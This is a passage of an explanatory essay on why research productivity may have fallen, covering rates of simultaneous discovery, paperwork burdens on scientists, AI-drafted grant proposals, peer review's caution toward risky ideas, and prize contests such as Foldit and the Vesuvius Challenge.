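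Losing a race hurts scientists less than they expect. Most teams that lose still publish, and their papers typically receive about 20% fewer citations than the winners' papers. Merton adds that duplicated work isn't necessarily wasted, because a second discovery helps confirm the first and makes other scientists more likely to notice it.

Surveys give a similar rate. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether somebody else had ever published their result first. 63% said this had happened at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that these projects were about half finished on average and estimates a risk of about 2.5% per project. At that rate, a scientist who completed 40 projects would have a 64% chance of being beaten to publication at least once. The two answers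 are therefore consistent, and the 63% figure doesn't imply that several people are working on most discoveries.

Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms in evolutionary medicine that later papers also used. In 5.6% of cases, more than one paper had introduced the term in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is nearer 2% or 3%, since some of these papers probably shared an author.

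Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited together in the same brackets, and found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The paired papers had similar wording and often appeared back to back in the same journal issue, so many are probably real double discoveries. The method can only detect papers that have enough citations and enough citing articles with full text available. The pairs make up well under 1% of the database, but this share is a minimum and is weak evidence of how common double discoveries are.

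The rate is even lower for patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so the patent office sometimes had to decide between rival inventors. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014. Clancy estimates that even if every case were a real double invention, they would make up only about 0.02% of patents.

Lemley cites research that seems to support the opposite conclusion, finding that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. Lawsuits are a poor sample of inventions, however, because firms are more likely to sue over valuable patents. Two products can also infringe the same broad patent without being the same invention.

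These counts leave out people who would have made a discovery but stopped when they heard that someone else had. Merton's view that every discovery is a potential multiple is therefore hard to refute or confirm, because a discovery credited to one person may have had others close behind or nobody else working on it. Merton acknowledges that historians also usually don't know how many people tried and failed. If funders cut the number of teams on a problem to avoid duplication, a discovery that looked inevitable might not happen for years.

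### How long a missed discovery can wait

A low rate of simultaneous discovery doesn't prove that a missed discovery will stay missed for long. Two discoveries usually count as independent only if the second comes before news of the first has spread, which may take a year or less. If the first person hadn't made the discovery, someone else could still have made it after that period.

In a rough calculation, Clancy treats the risk of losing a race as the chance that someone else would make the discovery in any given year. At 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will make the discovery in the next 20 years. At 10% a year, which might apply to an important problem with many people working on it, the chance that nobody will make it falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the most promising ideas usually have other people ready to find them, but ideas whose importance becomes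 clear only afterwards often do not.

The yearly chance need not stay constant. *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (Lipton, 2011) describes a model by Ken Regan in which mathematicians are equally likely to prove a theorem in any year. If a famous problem takes about 25 years to solve, and a second proof counts as independent when it appears within a year of the first, about 4% of prominent theorems should have simultaneous proofs. Lipton thinks the real share is higher. The mathematician Timothy Gowers and other commenters point out that problems become easier when someone develops a new tool, so several people may suddenly be able to solve the same one.

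In 1984, for example, four groups announced, within a few days of one another, a new way to tell knots apart. All had drawn on recent work by the mathematician Vaughan Jones. Another commenter on Lipton's post says that someone could easily have found the method in the 1960s. If so, everyone overlooked an easy discovery for about twenty years before four groups made it at once. Simultaneous discoveries may therefore show only that a clue has become widely known.

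The isolation of Soviet mathematicians during the Cold War offers some evidence on how long researchers can miss a discovery. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose work Clancy describes, give the example of the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. After the Iron Curtain fell, he found that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

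The rise in citations to Soviet work after 1990 suggests that Americans had missed other useful results. But the total number of mathematics papers and their citations changed little. Americans may have already learned of the most important Soviet ideas or discovered them independently.

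## How much of scientists' time is left for research?

Scientists who spend much of their week on forms and grant applications have less time to make discoveries, whether easy or hard. If paperwork has taken up a growing share of their time, research productivity would have fallen even with ideas as plentiful as before.

### What the surveys counted

The main evidence comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of American research institutions and federal agencies that tries to reduce the paperwork for federal grants. In 2005, 2012 and 2018, it surveyed academics who led federally funded projects. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) covers the second survey, which was sent to 53,428 project leaders at 111 institutions, and analyses the answers of 13,453. Participants reported how they divided their time on federally funded research among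 five activities.

| Activity | Average share of time, 2012 |
|---|---|
| Active research, from reading and experiments to writing papers | 57.7% |
| Writing proposals and budgets | 15.4% |
| Administration during the project, such as purchasing and managing staff | 13.6% |
| Progress and final reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award, such as applying for approvals | 5.7% |

Project leaders spent 42.3% of their federally funded research time on requirements rather than active research. They spent about half their working time on research of any kind, and almost three quarters of that on federal projects. The requirements therefore took up roughly 15% of their working week, and active research on federal projects about 21%.

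The 42.3% also includes some useful work, because planning a study is part of writing a proposal. In *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort*, a study of British health researchers, one interviewee says that the science in an application takes a lot of time but is valuable, unlike the rest of the application. Somebody would also have to buy supplies and manage staff even if there were no regulations. The estimates rely on memory, and only about a quarter of those invited gave usable answers. People who resent paperwork may have been more likely to take part.

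### A high share, but not clearly a rising one

The share was 42.3% in both of the first two surveys and 44.3% in 2018, or about 12 hours a week, according to *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025). The increase is statistically significant but amounts to only two percentage points in about 13 years. The 2018 survey appears to be the latest, since no later one is listed by Masucci or in the *Comment Letter to OSTP RFI Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (December 2025) from COGR, an association of research institutions.

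A constant administrative share of 42% would reduce how much scientists discover, but it couldn't make their productivity decline from year to year. Most participants in 2012 agreed that their administrative workload had grown over the previous five or six years, although the reported share was the same as in 2005. Schneider and colleagues had also expected an increase. Research fell from 58% to 50% of all working time between the two surveys, but the wording of that question changed, so the fall may not be real.

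The burden may have grown since 2018. According to the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), 62% of the federal research rules adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. But a count of rules is a poor measure of time, since some take minutes to comply with and others take months. There is even less evidence for the years before 2005. An FDP survey in the mid-1990s asked whether more flexible rules had saved time, but did not measure the total share of scientists' time that rules took up.

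### 34 days per application

Writing proposals takes more of scientists' time than any other single task except research itself. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) measured this in more detail by surveying medical researchers who had applied to Australia's main medical funding scheme in March 2012. The 285 participants in the analysis had submitted 632 proposals, which took an average of 34 working days each. For all 3,727 proposals in that round, this comes to 550 years of work. The salaries for that time would come to AU$66 million, about 14% of the scheme's budget.

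Only 731 proposals won funding, so researchers spent about 170 days writing proposals, including the failed ones, for each grant awarded. That is three quarters of a working year. Spending longer on a proposal didn't improve its chances. Applications were 80 to 120 pages long, but only nine of those pages contained the key scientific information.

Participants reported their own times, but they did so before they knew the results, so disappointment at being rejected could not have inflated the figures. The total leaves out the work of reviewers and administrators.

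The effort of competing for grants has clearly grown in some places, unlike the overall share in the American surveys. Applications to the Australian scheme doubled between 2003 and 2012, and success rates fell. In Britain, applications to the main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. That is 3.6 times as many applications per grant, and 3.6 times as much time spent writing them if each took as long as before.

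Shorter application forms do not always save applicants time. When the Australian funder streamlined its application, the average time spent on it rose from 34 days to 38, as Barnett, Graves and colleagues (2015) found in *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time*. But applicants to AusHSI, a smaller Australian funder with a limit of 1,200 words, needed only about seven days, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a review of such reforms.

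The size of the grants may explain the difference. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that AusHSI awarded 21 grants worth AU$1.2 million in total, an average of less than AU$60,000. Grants from the national scheme averaged more than AU$600,000. Applicants are competing with one another, so when the grants are that large, they will probably keep polishing their proposals however short the form is.

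### When AI writes the application

AI can already do much of the writing for grant proposals. *FundingClaw* (2026) describes a system that drafts complete proposals to fit the templates of several funders. But when proposals take less effort to write, people submit more of them.

Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon collected figures from 12 funders and found that applications rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Increases ranged from 14% for one British fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* from RoRI, the research institute that Wilsdon directs. Wilsdon said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* that early data for 2026 suggest even faster growth. Rees and Wilsdon think AI is a significant part of the cause. The timing fits, but they acknowledge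 there could be other explanations.

Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, found more direct evidence that applicants use AI. In 221,425 summaries of projects funded by UKRI and two American agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), words that language models overuse became between 27% and 54% more common after the release of ChatGPT. These words have since become less common at NSF and UKRI, though that may only mean that newer models write differently.

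Using AI may improve applicants' chances of winning grants. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that, at two American universities, proposals with heavy AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to receive NIH funding than those with little. It found no such link at NSF, and the NIH result is a correlation. If the advantage is real, it should shrink as more applicants use AI, because better-written proposals do not increase the number of grants.

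Suppose 100 applicants each spend 34 days on a proposal, for a total of 3,400 days. If AI cuts this to 10 days each and the number of proposals rises to 157, the total falls to 1,570 days. But reviewers now have 57% more to read, and most reviewers are scientists. Panel members in the Australian scheme already had 50 to 100 proposals to rank.

Funders are also starting to use AI. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to identify applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people check the rejections, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). UKRI has pledged to halve its processing times by 2031, partly through automation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

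### Could lost time explain an 18-fold fall?

Suppose scientists once spent 75% of their funded research time on active research, and now spend 56%, as in the 2018 survey. The 75% is a guess, since nobody measured the share in earlier decades. Each scientist would once have done about 1.3 times as much research as now (75 ÷ 56).

Even if scientists had once done no paperwork, its growth to 44% would explain only a 1.8-fold fall in research productivity. Active research would have had to drop from 75% of the time to about 4% to explain the whole 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips.

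This explanation also fits chips poorly because companies such as Intel do much of the chip research. Their engineers may face plenty of internal bureaucracy, but the FDP surveys don't measure it.

Paperwork also costs money. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, so the salaries of staff hired by universities to deal with the rules can count as research effort. The National Academies cite an estimate that one NIH policy on data sharing costs nearly $1.4 million a year at each institution with more than $100 million in federal research funds. That is at most 1.4% of those funds, so ten equally expensive rules would take no more than 14%.

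### Interruptions, delays and abandoned projects

An hour of paperwork may take away more than an hour of research. Project leaders in 2012 dealt with almost nine different kinds of administrative duty a year on average, and a scientist who stops to fill in a form may need time to get back into a difficult problem. If every hour of paperwork took away another half hour of research, the factor of 1.3 would rise to about 1.8. If it took away another full hour, the factor would be about 4. The surveys did not measure this extra loss, and a full hour seems extreme.

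Scientists may also lose time waiting for funding. Major funding schemes now often take more than 18 months from start to finish, according to *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026). Scientists can work on something else while they wait, so the delay need not reduce how much they produce in a year, but it does slow progress when each project depends on the results of the last. If every three years of work must wait 18 months for funding, a chain of such projects takes 1.5 times as long. Combining this with the most extreme assumption about interruptions gives a factor of about 6, which is only a third of the fall in research productivity for chips.

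Some projects never start. A quarter of the project leaders in 2012 said they were less likely to apply for federal grants than in the past. The National Academies add that some small and medium-sized universities avoid research with even a slight risk of breaking the rules. The effect on research productivity is hard to estimate because a scientist who drops one project usually takes up another, so the loss depends on how much better the first would have been.

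Paperwork probably hurts small, cheap projects most. About 170 days of writing per grant may be tolerable for a grant that supports a team for five years, but it makes no sense for an idea somebody could test in a month. The nurse in the heartburn tablet example has no research office to help with the forms. Paperwork is therefore a more plausible explanation for the neglect of cheap ideas than for the long decline in research productivity, although nobody has counted the cheap ideas people gave up because of it.

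### Why the rules are hard to cut

Some of the most time-consuming rules exist to prevent serious harm. In 2012, almost 80% of project leaders who worked with animals said that the animal-care rules took substantial time away from research. About 70% said the same of the rules that protect human participants. The National Academies defend careful oversight as a way to protect animals, human participants, the public and the environment, and argue that taxpayers need to know how scientists spend their money. High standards can also make results more reliable, which saves later researchers from building on mistakes.

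The National Academies object mainly to rules that overlap, contradict one another or treat low-risk work as if it were dangerous. For example, two federal agencies oversee animal research, and their requirements sometimes conflict. Universities add to the burden by interpreting unclear rules in the strictest way. Licitra explains in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* that no single repeal would free much time, because the burden comes from many separate requirements.

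Reformers have made little progress. In 2016 an earlier National Academies committee proposed 40 actions, including creating a board to coordinate research rules. Congress told the White House budget office to create the board, but the office never did, and its authority expired in 2021. The government did adopt a proposal to let one ethics board review a study at several institutions, but then made this compulsory, which caused new difficulties. New requirements have largely cancelled out whatever time the reforms saved. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal at least ten rules for every new one, but the FDP has not since published a survey that could show whether scientists have more time.

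When reforms save scientists time, they seem to put most of it into scholarly work. In the mid-1990s survey, more than 2,500 academics reported that 90% of the time they had saved went into such work, most of it research. Project leaders in 2012 estimated that adequate administrative help would reduce the share of time they spent on requirements from 42% to about 31%. If they put all the time saved into active research, they would spend about a fifth more time on it.

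## Do funders and reviewers turn away promising unusual ideas?

Spending less time on paperwork would do little for a scientist whose best idea reviewers reject. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work, but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant but advised him to drop the third project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) reports that he put almost all his effort into it anyway and had strong evidence within four years that it worked. When he applied to renew the grant in 1984, the reviewers told him they were glad he had ignored the advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

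Reviewers can misjudge an important idea. But this one survived, because Capecchi could spend the grant on a project the reviewers disliked. We also can't tell from one success how many of the projects that reviewers dismiss would have failed.

### Do reviewers mark down novelty?

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 researchers at an American medical school to review proposals for research on hormone-related disease. Each reviewer received 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, and rated each one's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

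A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured its novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed. A proposal to test a heartburn tablet on hearing loss would probably contain several new pairs.

After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and the format of the proposal, they estimated that going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation of all the scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a small increase in novelty raised the score when novelty was low.

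This estimate is weaker evidence than the random design suggests. The study randomised who read each proposal, but not how novel the proposal was, and Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel ideas might be worth less on average. They also had the data for these adjustments for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, which cover about 49 proposals at about 14 reviewers each. Without the adjustments, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. So even if reviewers disliked novelty in itself, the novel proposals seem to have had other strengths that almost made up for it.

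The random design gives better evidence about the effect of reviewers' expertise. Reviewers scored proposals closest to their own work about one point lower than those furthest from it, perhaps because they noticed more faults. If only the closest expert had scored each one, proposals would have moved an average of 32 places in the ranking of 150, so an applicant's chances depend heavily on who reads the proposal.

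### Risky grants and renewal

A project can be novel or risky without being both. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors in the mid-19th century to wash their hands. This advice carried little technical risk, but it put his career at risk because his observations contradicted established medical opinion.

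The study covers 103,164 funding periods of the R01, the NIH's standard project grant, between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can compete for renewal at the end of each period. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for differences between the scientists, institutions and grants.

| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate, percentage points | Relative fall |
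|---|---|---|
| Disruptive results, which challenge earlier work | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Extreme results, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| A move away from the scientist's own earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Work unlike what others in the field are doing | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The more novel grants, by contrast, were renewed at higher rates. Reviewers therefore seem more wary of risk than of novelty. *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock reviews, also found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

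Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk by what each grant produced rather than by what the scientist had proposed. Their second measure counts failures as well as breakthroughs, so reviewers may partly have been refusing to renew work that had gone badly. That explanation fits less well for work that merely differed from what others were doing, but the penalty for such work was also the smallest.

Some of the penalty for risky work may be sensible, since scientists can be overconfident about their own projects. To check whether it was excessive, Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants after renewal. Patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often, which suggests that risky work had to meet a higher standard to be renewed. However, a few very large successes could raise the average for risky projects even if reviewers held everyone to the same standard. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found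 a sharper penalty for new investigators, and their data leave out everyone who failed to win a first grant.

### How well scores predict results

Reviewers can recognise good work to some extent. Among 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer highly cited papers and 14% fewer related patents. These comparisons control for the field, the year and the applicant's track record, so reviewers were not just rewarding famous scientists.

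But the scores poorly predict how any single grant will turn out. Papers from the average grant received 291 citations, so the 15% difference comes to about 44 citations, while the standard deviation between grants was 574. Even among proposals that scored in the top fifth, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in output. Reviewers can therefore be right on average and still turn away some of the best ideas.

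### Why rejected proposals are hard to judge

These figures cover only funded proposals. A direct test would compare those proposals with rejected ones, but money itself helps scientists produce more, so funded projects should do better even if reviewers chose at random.

Rejection doesn't always end a project. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, so at least half continue in some form. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an estimate that an NIH grant adds only about one publication over five years, partly because unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. The projects that continue probably aren't typical, since the scientists behind them believed in them enough to persist or had other funders.

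Most researchers cannot get data on rejected NIH applications, and the agency destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect confidentiality. Scientists who expect reviewers to be cautious may never submit their riskiest ideas, so even complete records would leave out some neglected ideas.

The value of unusual work can also take a long time to become clear. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001, counting an article as novel if it combined earlier knowledge in new ways. They found that novel articles gained recognition later and were less likely to be among the most cited over a short period. Novel articles also tended to appear in journals with lower citation rates than expected. A funder who judges scientists by their recent citations would therefore undervalue this work. But the study includes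 only published articles, so it leaves out unusual projects that never produced one.

If a risky project fails, the funder may be unable to tell whether it was a reasonable gamble or a bad idea, because either can end without a paper, patent or product.

### When a leading scientist dies

Some ideas go untried because outsiders hesitate to challenge a field's leading figure. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research. They compared these scientists' narrow fields with similar fields whose leading figures were still alive.

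After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the 1% most cited rose by about 38%. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before. They worked on its central questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere.

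Few of the stars could have blocked these outsiders directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels, and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a very prominent scientist was enough to deter outsiders. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars, but by less than 4% after the other deaths. Former collaborators may also have kept outsiders out. Growth was weaker where more of these collaborators sat on NIH panels, although these comparisons are less certain.

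This is good evidence that outsiders had been passing up valuable work. But the outsiders did not publish more papers overall after moving into the star's field, so their new work replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues consider the overall effect on society ambiguous. A dominant scientist can help a young field by giving it shared methods and assumptions.

### Funding that tolerates failure

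The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, encourages scientists to take risks. It funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time, and lets them change direction. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other support. The first review is fairly lenient and ends about 16% of appointments, compared with 28% at the second.

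In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who depended on other grants, mainly from the NIH. They measured how each group's output changed, adjusting for the scientists' earlier records. HHMI appointment was associated with 39% more papers and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. The difference appeared only after four or five years, so a three-year review could easily have missed it.

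The HHMI scientists also published 35% more "flops" (papers that did worse than any they had published before their appointment). This is weak evidence of greater risk-taking, because they published more papers of all kinds and the share that flopped may hardly have changed. Their choice of topics is better evidence. The keywords on their later papers overlapped with those on their earlier papers about 10% less than the prize winners' did.

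HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so its selectors may have recognised people who were about to do well. The scientists also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The blog Nintil calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would scale up. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily a programme for such exceptional scientists could expand. Patient funding plausibly helps some very good scientists attempt more important work, but nobody knows how much it would help the average scientist.

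### Other ways to choose

The NIH has its own awards for high-risk research, and in 2021 it made 106 of them, worth $329 million over five years. Its annual budget was already $28.4 billion in 2007, so these awards are about 1% of its spending. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) doubt that such schemes can succeed without wider changes to peer review. They say scientists often use the NIH's smaller exploratory grants to prepare for an R01, which encourages them to publish something quickly rather than take risks.

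In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme set up in 2020 to fund Covid research, 78% said they would change their research substantially if grant agencies did not constrain them. Many wanted to be more ambitious or to test ideas that others thought unlikely to work. This suggests that scientists have unusual ideas they aren't pursuing, but it doesn't show whether those ideas are good.

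Funders could also change how they combine reviewers' scores. Under averaging, a proposal that ten reviewers all score 7 beats one that five score 10 and five score 3, which averages 6.5, even though half the reviewers think the second is outstanding. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging works against novel ideas because they are less likely to get consistently high scores. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that funders could give more weight to a reviewer who strongly supports a proposal. That might have helped an idea like Semmelweis's if at least one reviewer believed in it, but not Capecchi's third project, which the reviewers all disliked.

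In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weakest proposals before the funder draws at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method for exploratory grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels cannot choose between proposals. A lottery makes sense when scores predict so little about individual projects, but reviewers would still have removed Capecchi's idea before the draw.

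Lotteries could also make rejected proposals easier to study, because only luck separates the winners from the losers in the draw. But scientific results vary so much that a useful study would have to be large. Given the spread of citations among R01 grants, it would need about 250 projects in each group to reliably detect a 50% difference, and about 6,000 to detect a 10% difference. A funder as large as the NIH could run such trials, and Azoulay (2023) has proposed four randomised experiments with its review process.

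### How large would the neglected stock have to be?

Like paperwork, reviewers' caution could explain falling research productivity only if it had grown a lot over time or become much more harmful. Fiercer competition for grants may have had this effect, but the studies above mostly measure how cautious reviewers are, not how that has changed. Grant committees also have little influence over company research on chips and drugs.

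Research productivity in the American economy fell about eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Even if every research funder could double the number of important discoveries per dollar by copying HHMI, which is a very optimistic assumption, productivity would still be only a quarter of its former level. The doubling would offset about 13 years of decline at the long-run rate.

Clearing a backlog of neglected ideas could have a larger effect for a while, but the backlog would have to be enormous. If a field now makes 100 discoveries a year and was once eight times as productive, returning to that productivity for ten years would mean making 8,000 discoveries on the same budget. The field would otherwise take 80 years to make that many, and each would have to cost an eighth of what a discovery costs today.

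Abandoned grant proposals are unlikely to provide that many. If a funder accepts 15 of every 100 proposals and scientists abandon a third to a half of the rest, that leaves 28 to 42 abandoned proposals, or two to three for each one funded. Paying for all of them would produce more discoveries, but it would raise research productivity only if they were better value than the funded proposals. To raise it eightfold, a funder would have to find proposals eight times as productive as the ones it now supports. Proposals with better scores tend to have somewhat better results, so the average rejected proposal is probably slightly worse than the average funded one.

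A few rejected ideas could still be worth far more than the rest. Capecchi's technique helped researchers learn what thousands of genes do and gave them animals for testing treatments.

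## How often do outsiders solve what experts could not?

Grant reviewers have to judge a project before anyone has done the work. A prize contest pays only for results, so its organisers can let anyone enter without guessing who will succeed. If outsiders often solve problems that experts could not, many fields probably contain cheap discoveries that their own members overlook.

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could solve the problem. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved it with an accurate clock. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009), a study of modern contests, opens with this story.

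### How a broadcast contest works

The contests took place on InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly. A firm that can't solve a problem works with InnoCentive's staff to write a two- or three-page description, which includes the criteria for a solution, the deadline and the prize. Anyone can register and read a summary, and those who accept the confidentiality terms can read the rest. Entrants work separately and don't know who else is trying. The firm's scientists judge the entries without knowing who sent them, and the winner gives up the rights to the solution in return for the prize.

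Such a contest can work even if almost every entrant fails, because the firm needs only one good answer. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from 26 firms. On average, 241 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted a solution. The firms awarded prizes for 49 problems, or 29.5%. The average prize on offer was about $30,000.

Entrants who answered a survey had spent an average of 43 hours on their solutions. At that rate, all the entries, including the failures, took about 1,400 hours per problem solved, or about three quarters of a working year. This leaves out the time of people who read a problem and gave up, but it is still short compared with the several years some of the firms had already spent on their problems.

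### Does distance from the field help?

In the survey, entrants also rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, after adjusting for other differences such as time spent.

The result is thin evidence that outsiders do better, though it is often cited as proof. Only 39 of the 320 people in the analysis were winners, and the effect was barely statistically significant. The average score was 2.9, so most entrants were working fairly close to their own fields. People whose knowledge was useless for a problem presumably didn't enter, and Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that success may fall again at greater distances from the solver's field. The firms had also already tried many of the obvious approaches, which gave an advantage to anyone with a different one.

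These outsiders were not amateurs, as about 65% of those surveyed had a PhD. Entrants with fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win, so specialising in another field seems to have helped. Almost three quarters of the winners based their solution at least partly on existing work. In one case, a laboratory could not explain the toxicological significance of an abnormality it had observed, even after consulting outside specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in crystallography.

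How much work a discovery takes depends on who attempts it, although each entry on the imaginary list of 100 discoveries had a single figure. A discovery that would take one field years of work may take someone with the right method a few weeks.

Women who entered were also more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that the contests attracted talented women whom the scientific establishment had kept at its margins, or that women entered only when they were very confident. But only seven of the surveyed winners were women, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

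### A biology problem without the biology

*Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people with no background in a field could improve its tools. Immune cells build antibody genes by joining short segments of DNA. The genes also acquire mutations, and DNA is inserted or deleted at the joins. Researchers need to work out which segments went into each gene, often for 100,000 genes at a time.

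The organisers removed all the biology from the problem. Contestants received long strings of letters and had to find the three shorter strings that made up each one. The contest ran for two weeks on TopCoder, a website for competitive programmers, with $6,000 in prizes. None of the 122 people who submitted code was a computational biologist.

Thirty of the entries were more accurate than MegaBLAST, a standard NIH tool that identified 72% of the segments correctly. Sixteen also beat one organiser's specialised program, which scored 77%. Eight entries reached 80%, close to the highest score possible. The three fastest processed a million sequences in 16 seconds, while the specialised program took 47 minutes and MegaBLAST took more than four hours.

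These gains are impressive, but the experts had not set a very high standard. MegaBLAST is a general-purpose tool, and a single team wrote the other program. The contest showed that the existing software was easy to improve, but not that computational biologists had tried and failed to make it faster.

The price also understates the labour involved. Contestants reported 2,684 hours of work, so the prizes came to about $2.20 an hour. The organisers spent further time preparing three sets of test data and a scoring rule that contestants could not easily exploit. *Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019) describes large gains in three more contests, but these are selected examples, so they can't show how often such contests fail.

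### An enzyme that resisted the experts

Players of the online game Foldit fold proteins and score points for realistic shapes. The idea came from volunteers who had lent their computers to the biochemist David Baker's protein-folding project. Baker recalls in the interview *Protein designer David Baker* that they watched the program at work and wrote to say they could do better.

In 2011, players of the game Foldit helped to solve the structure of an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. To work out a protein's structure from a crystal, researchers often need a roughly correct model to start from. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) reports that every available program and existing model had failed. The players produced more than a million new models, and one was good enough for the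 scientists' software to find the structure. Scientific American's *Foldit Gamers Solve Riddle of HIV Enzyme within 3 Weeks* reports that the problem had stumped scientists for a decade.

Here the experts had tried to solve the problem themselves. But they had also grown the crystals, collected the X-ray data and written the game, and the players started from a structure that scientists had measured with another technique.

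The players' wider record is mixed. Discover's *Computer gamers solve problem in AIDS research that puzzled scientists for years* reports that they could not match the best research groups in many categories of a contest for predicting protein structures. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a later contest to build a model from crystal data, in which a team of players produced a more accurate structure than trained crystallographers, students or automatic programs.

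Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, gave players 58 poor-quality published structures to repair. Starting from the players' versions improved the overall quality score in 43 cases, but the fit to the experimental data improved significantly in only four cases and got significantly worse in four others.

### Reading burnt scrolls

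The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls into lumps of charcoal that nobody can open without severely damaging them. In March 2023, Brent Seales and two partners from the technology industry launched the Vesuvius Challenge, which offered more than $1 million for reading the scrolls from X-ray scans. Most of the organisers thought the chance of success by the end of the year was below 30%. Three students succeeded, recovering 15 columns of Greek text and winning $700,000.

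The Vesuvius Challenge (2024) credits Seales's laboratory with two decades of groundwork before the contest, including the first scans of the scrolls, software for unrolling them digitally and proof that X-rays could detect the ink. The organisers also hired three people to trace the layers of papyrus by hand, because the job was slow and tedious and a prize could not guarantee pay. In the resulting images, the contestant Casey Handmer noticed a crackled texture in the shape of letters. Luke Farritor, one of the three winners, then trained a computer model to find more of it.

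Because a grand prize alone might have led contestants to hide their progress from one another, the organisers also offered smaller prizes about every two months and required winners to publish their code or findings. Sharper scans later confirmed the text found in 2023, so it was not an artefact of the models.

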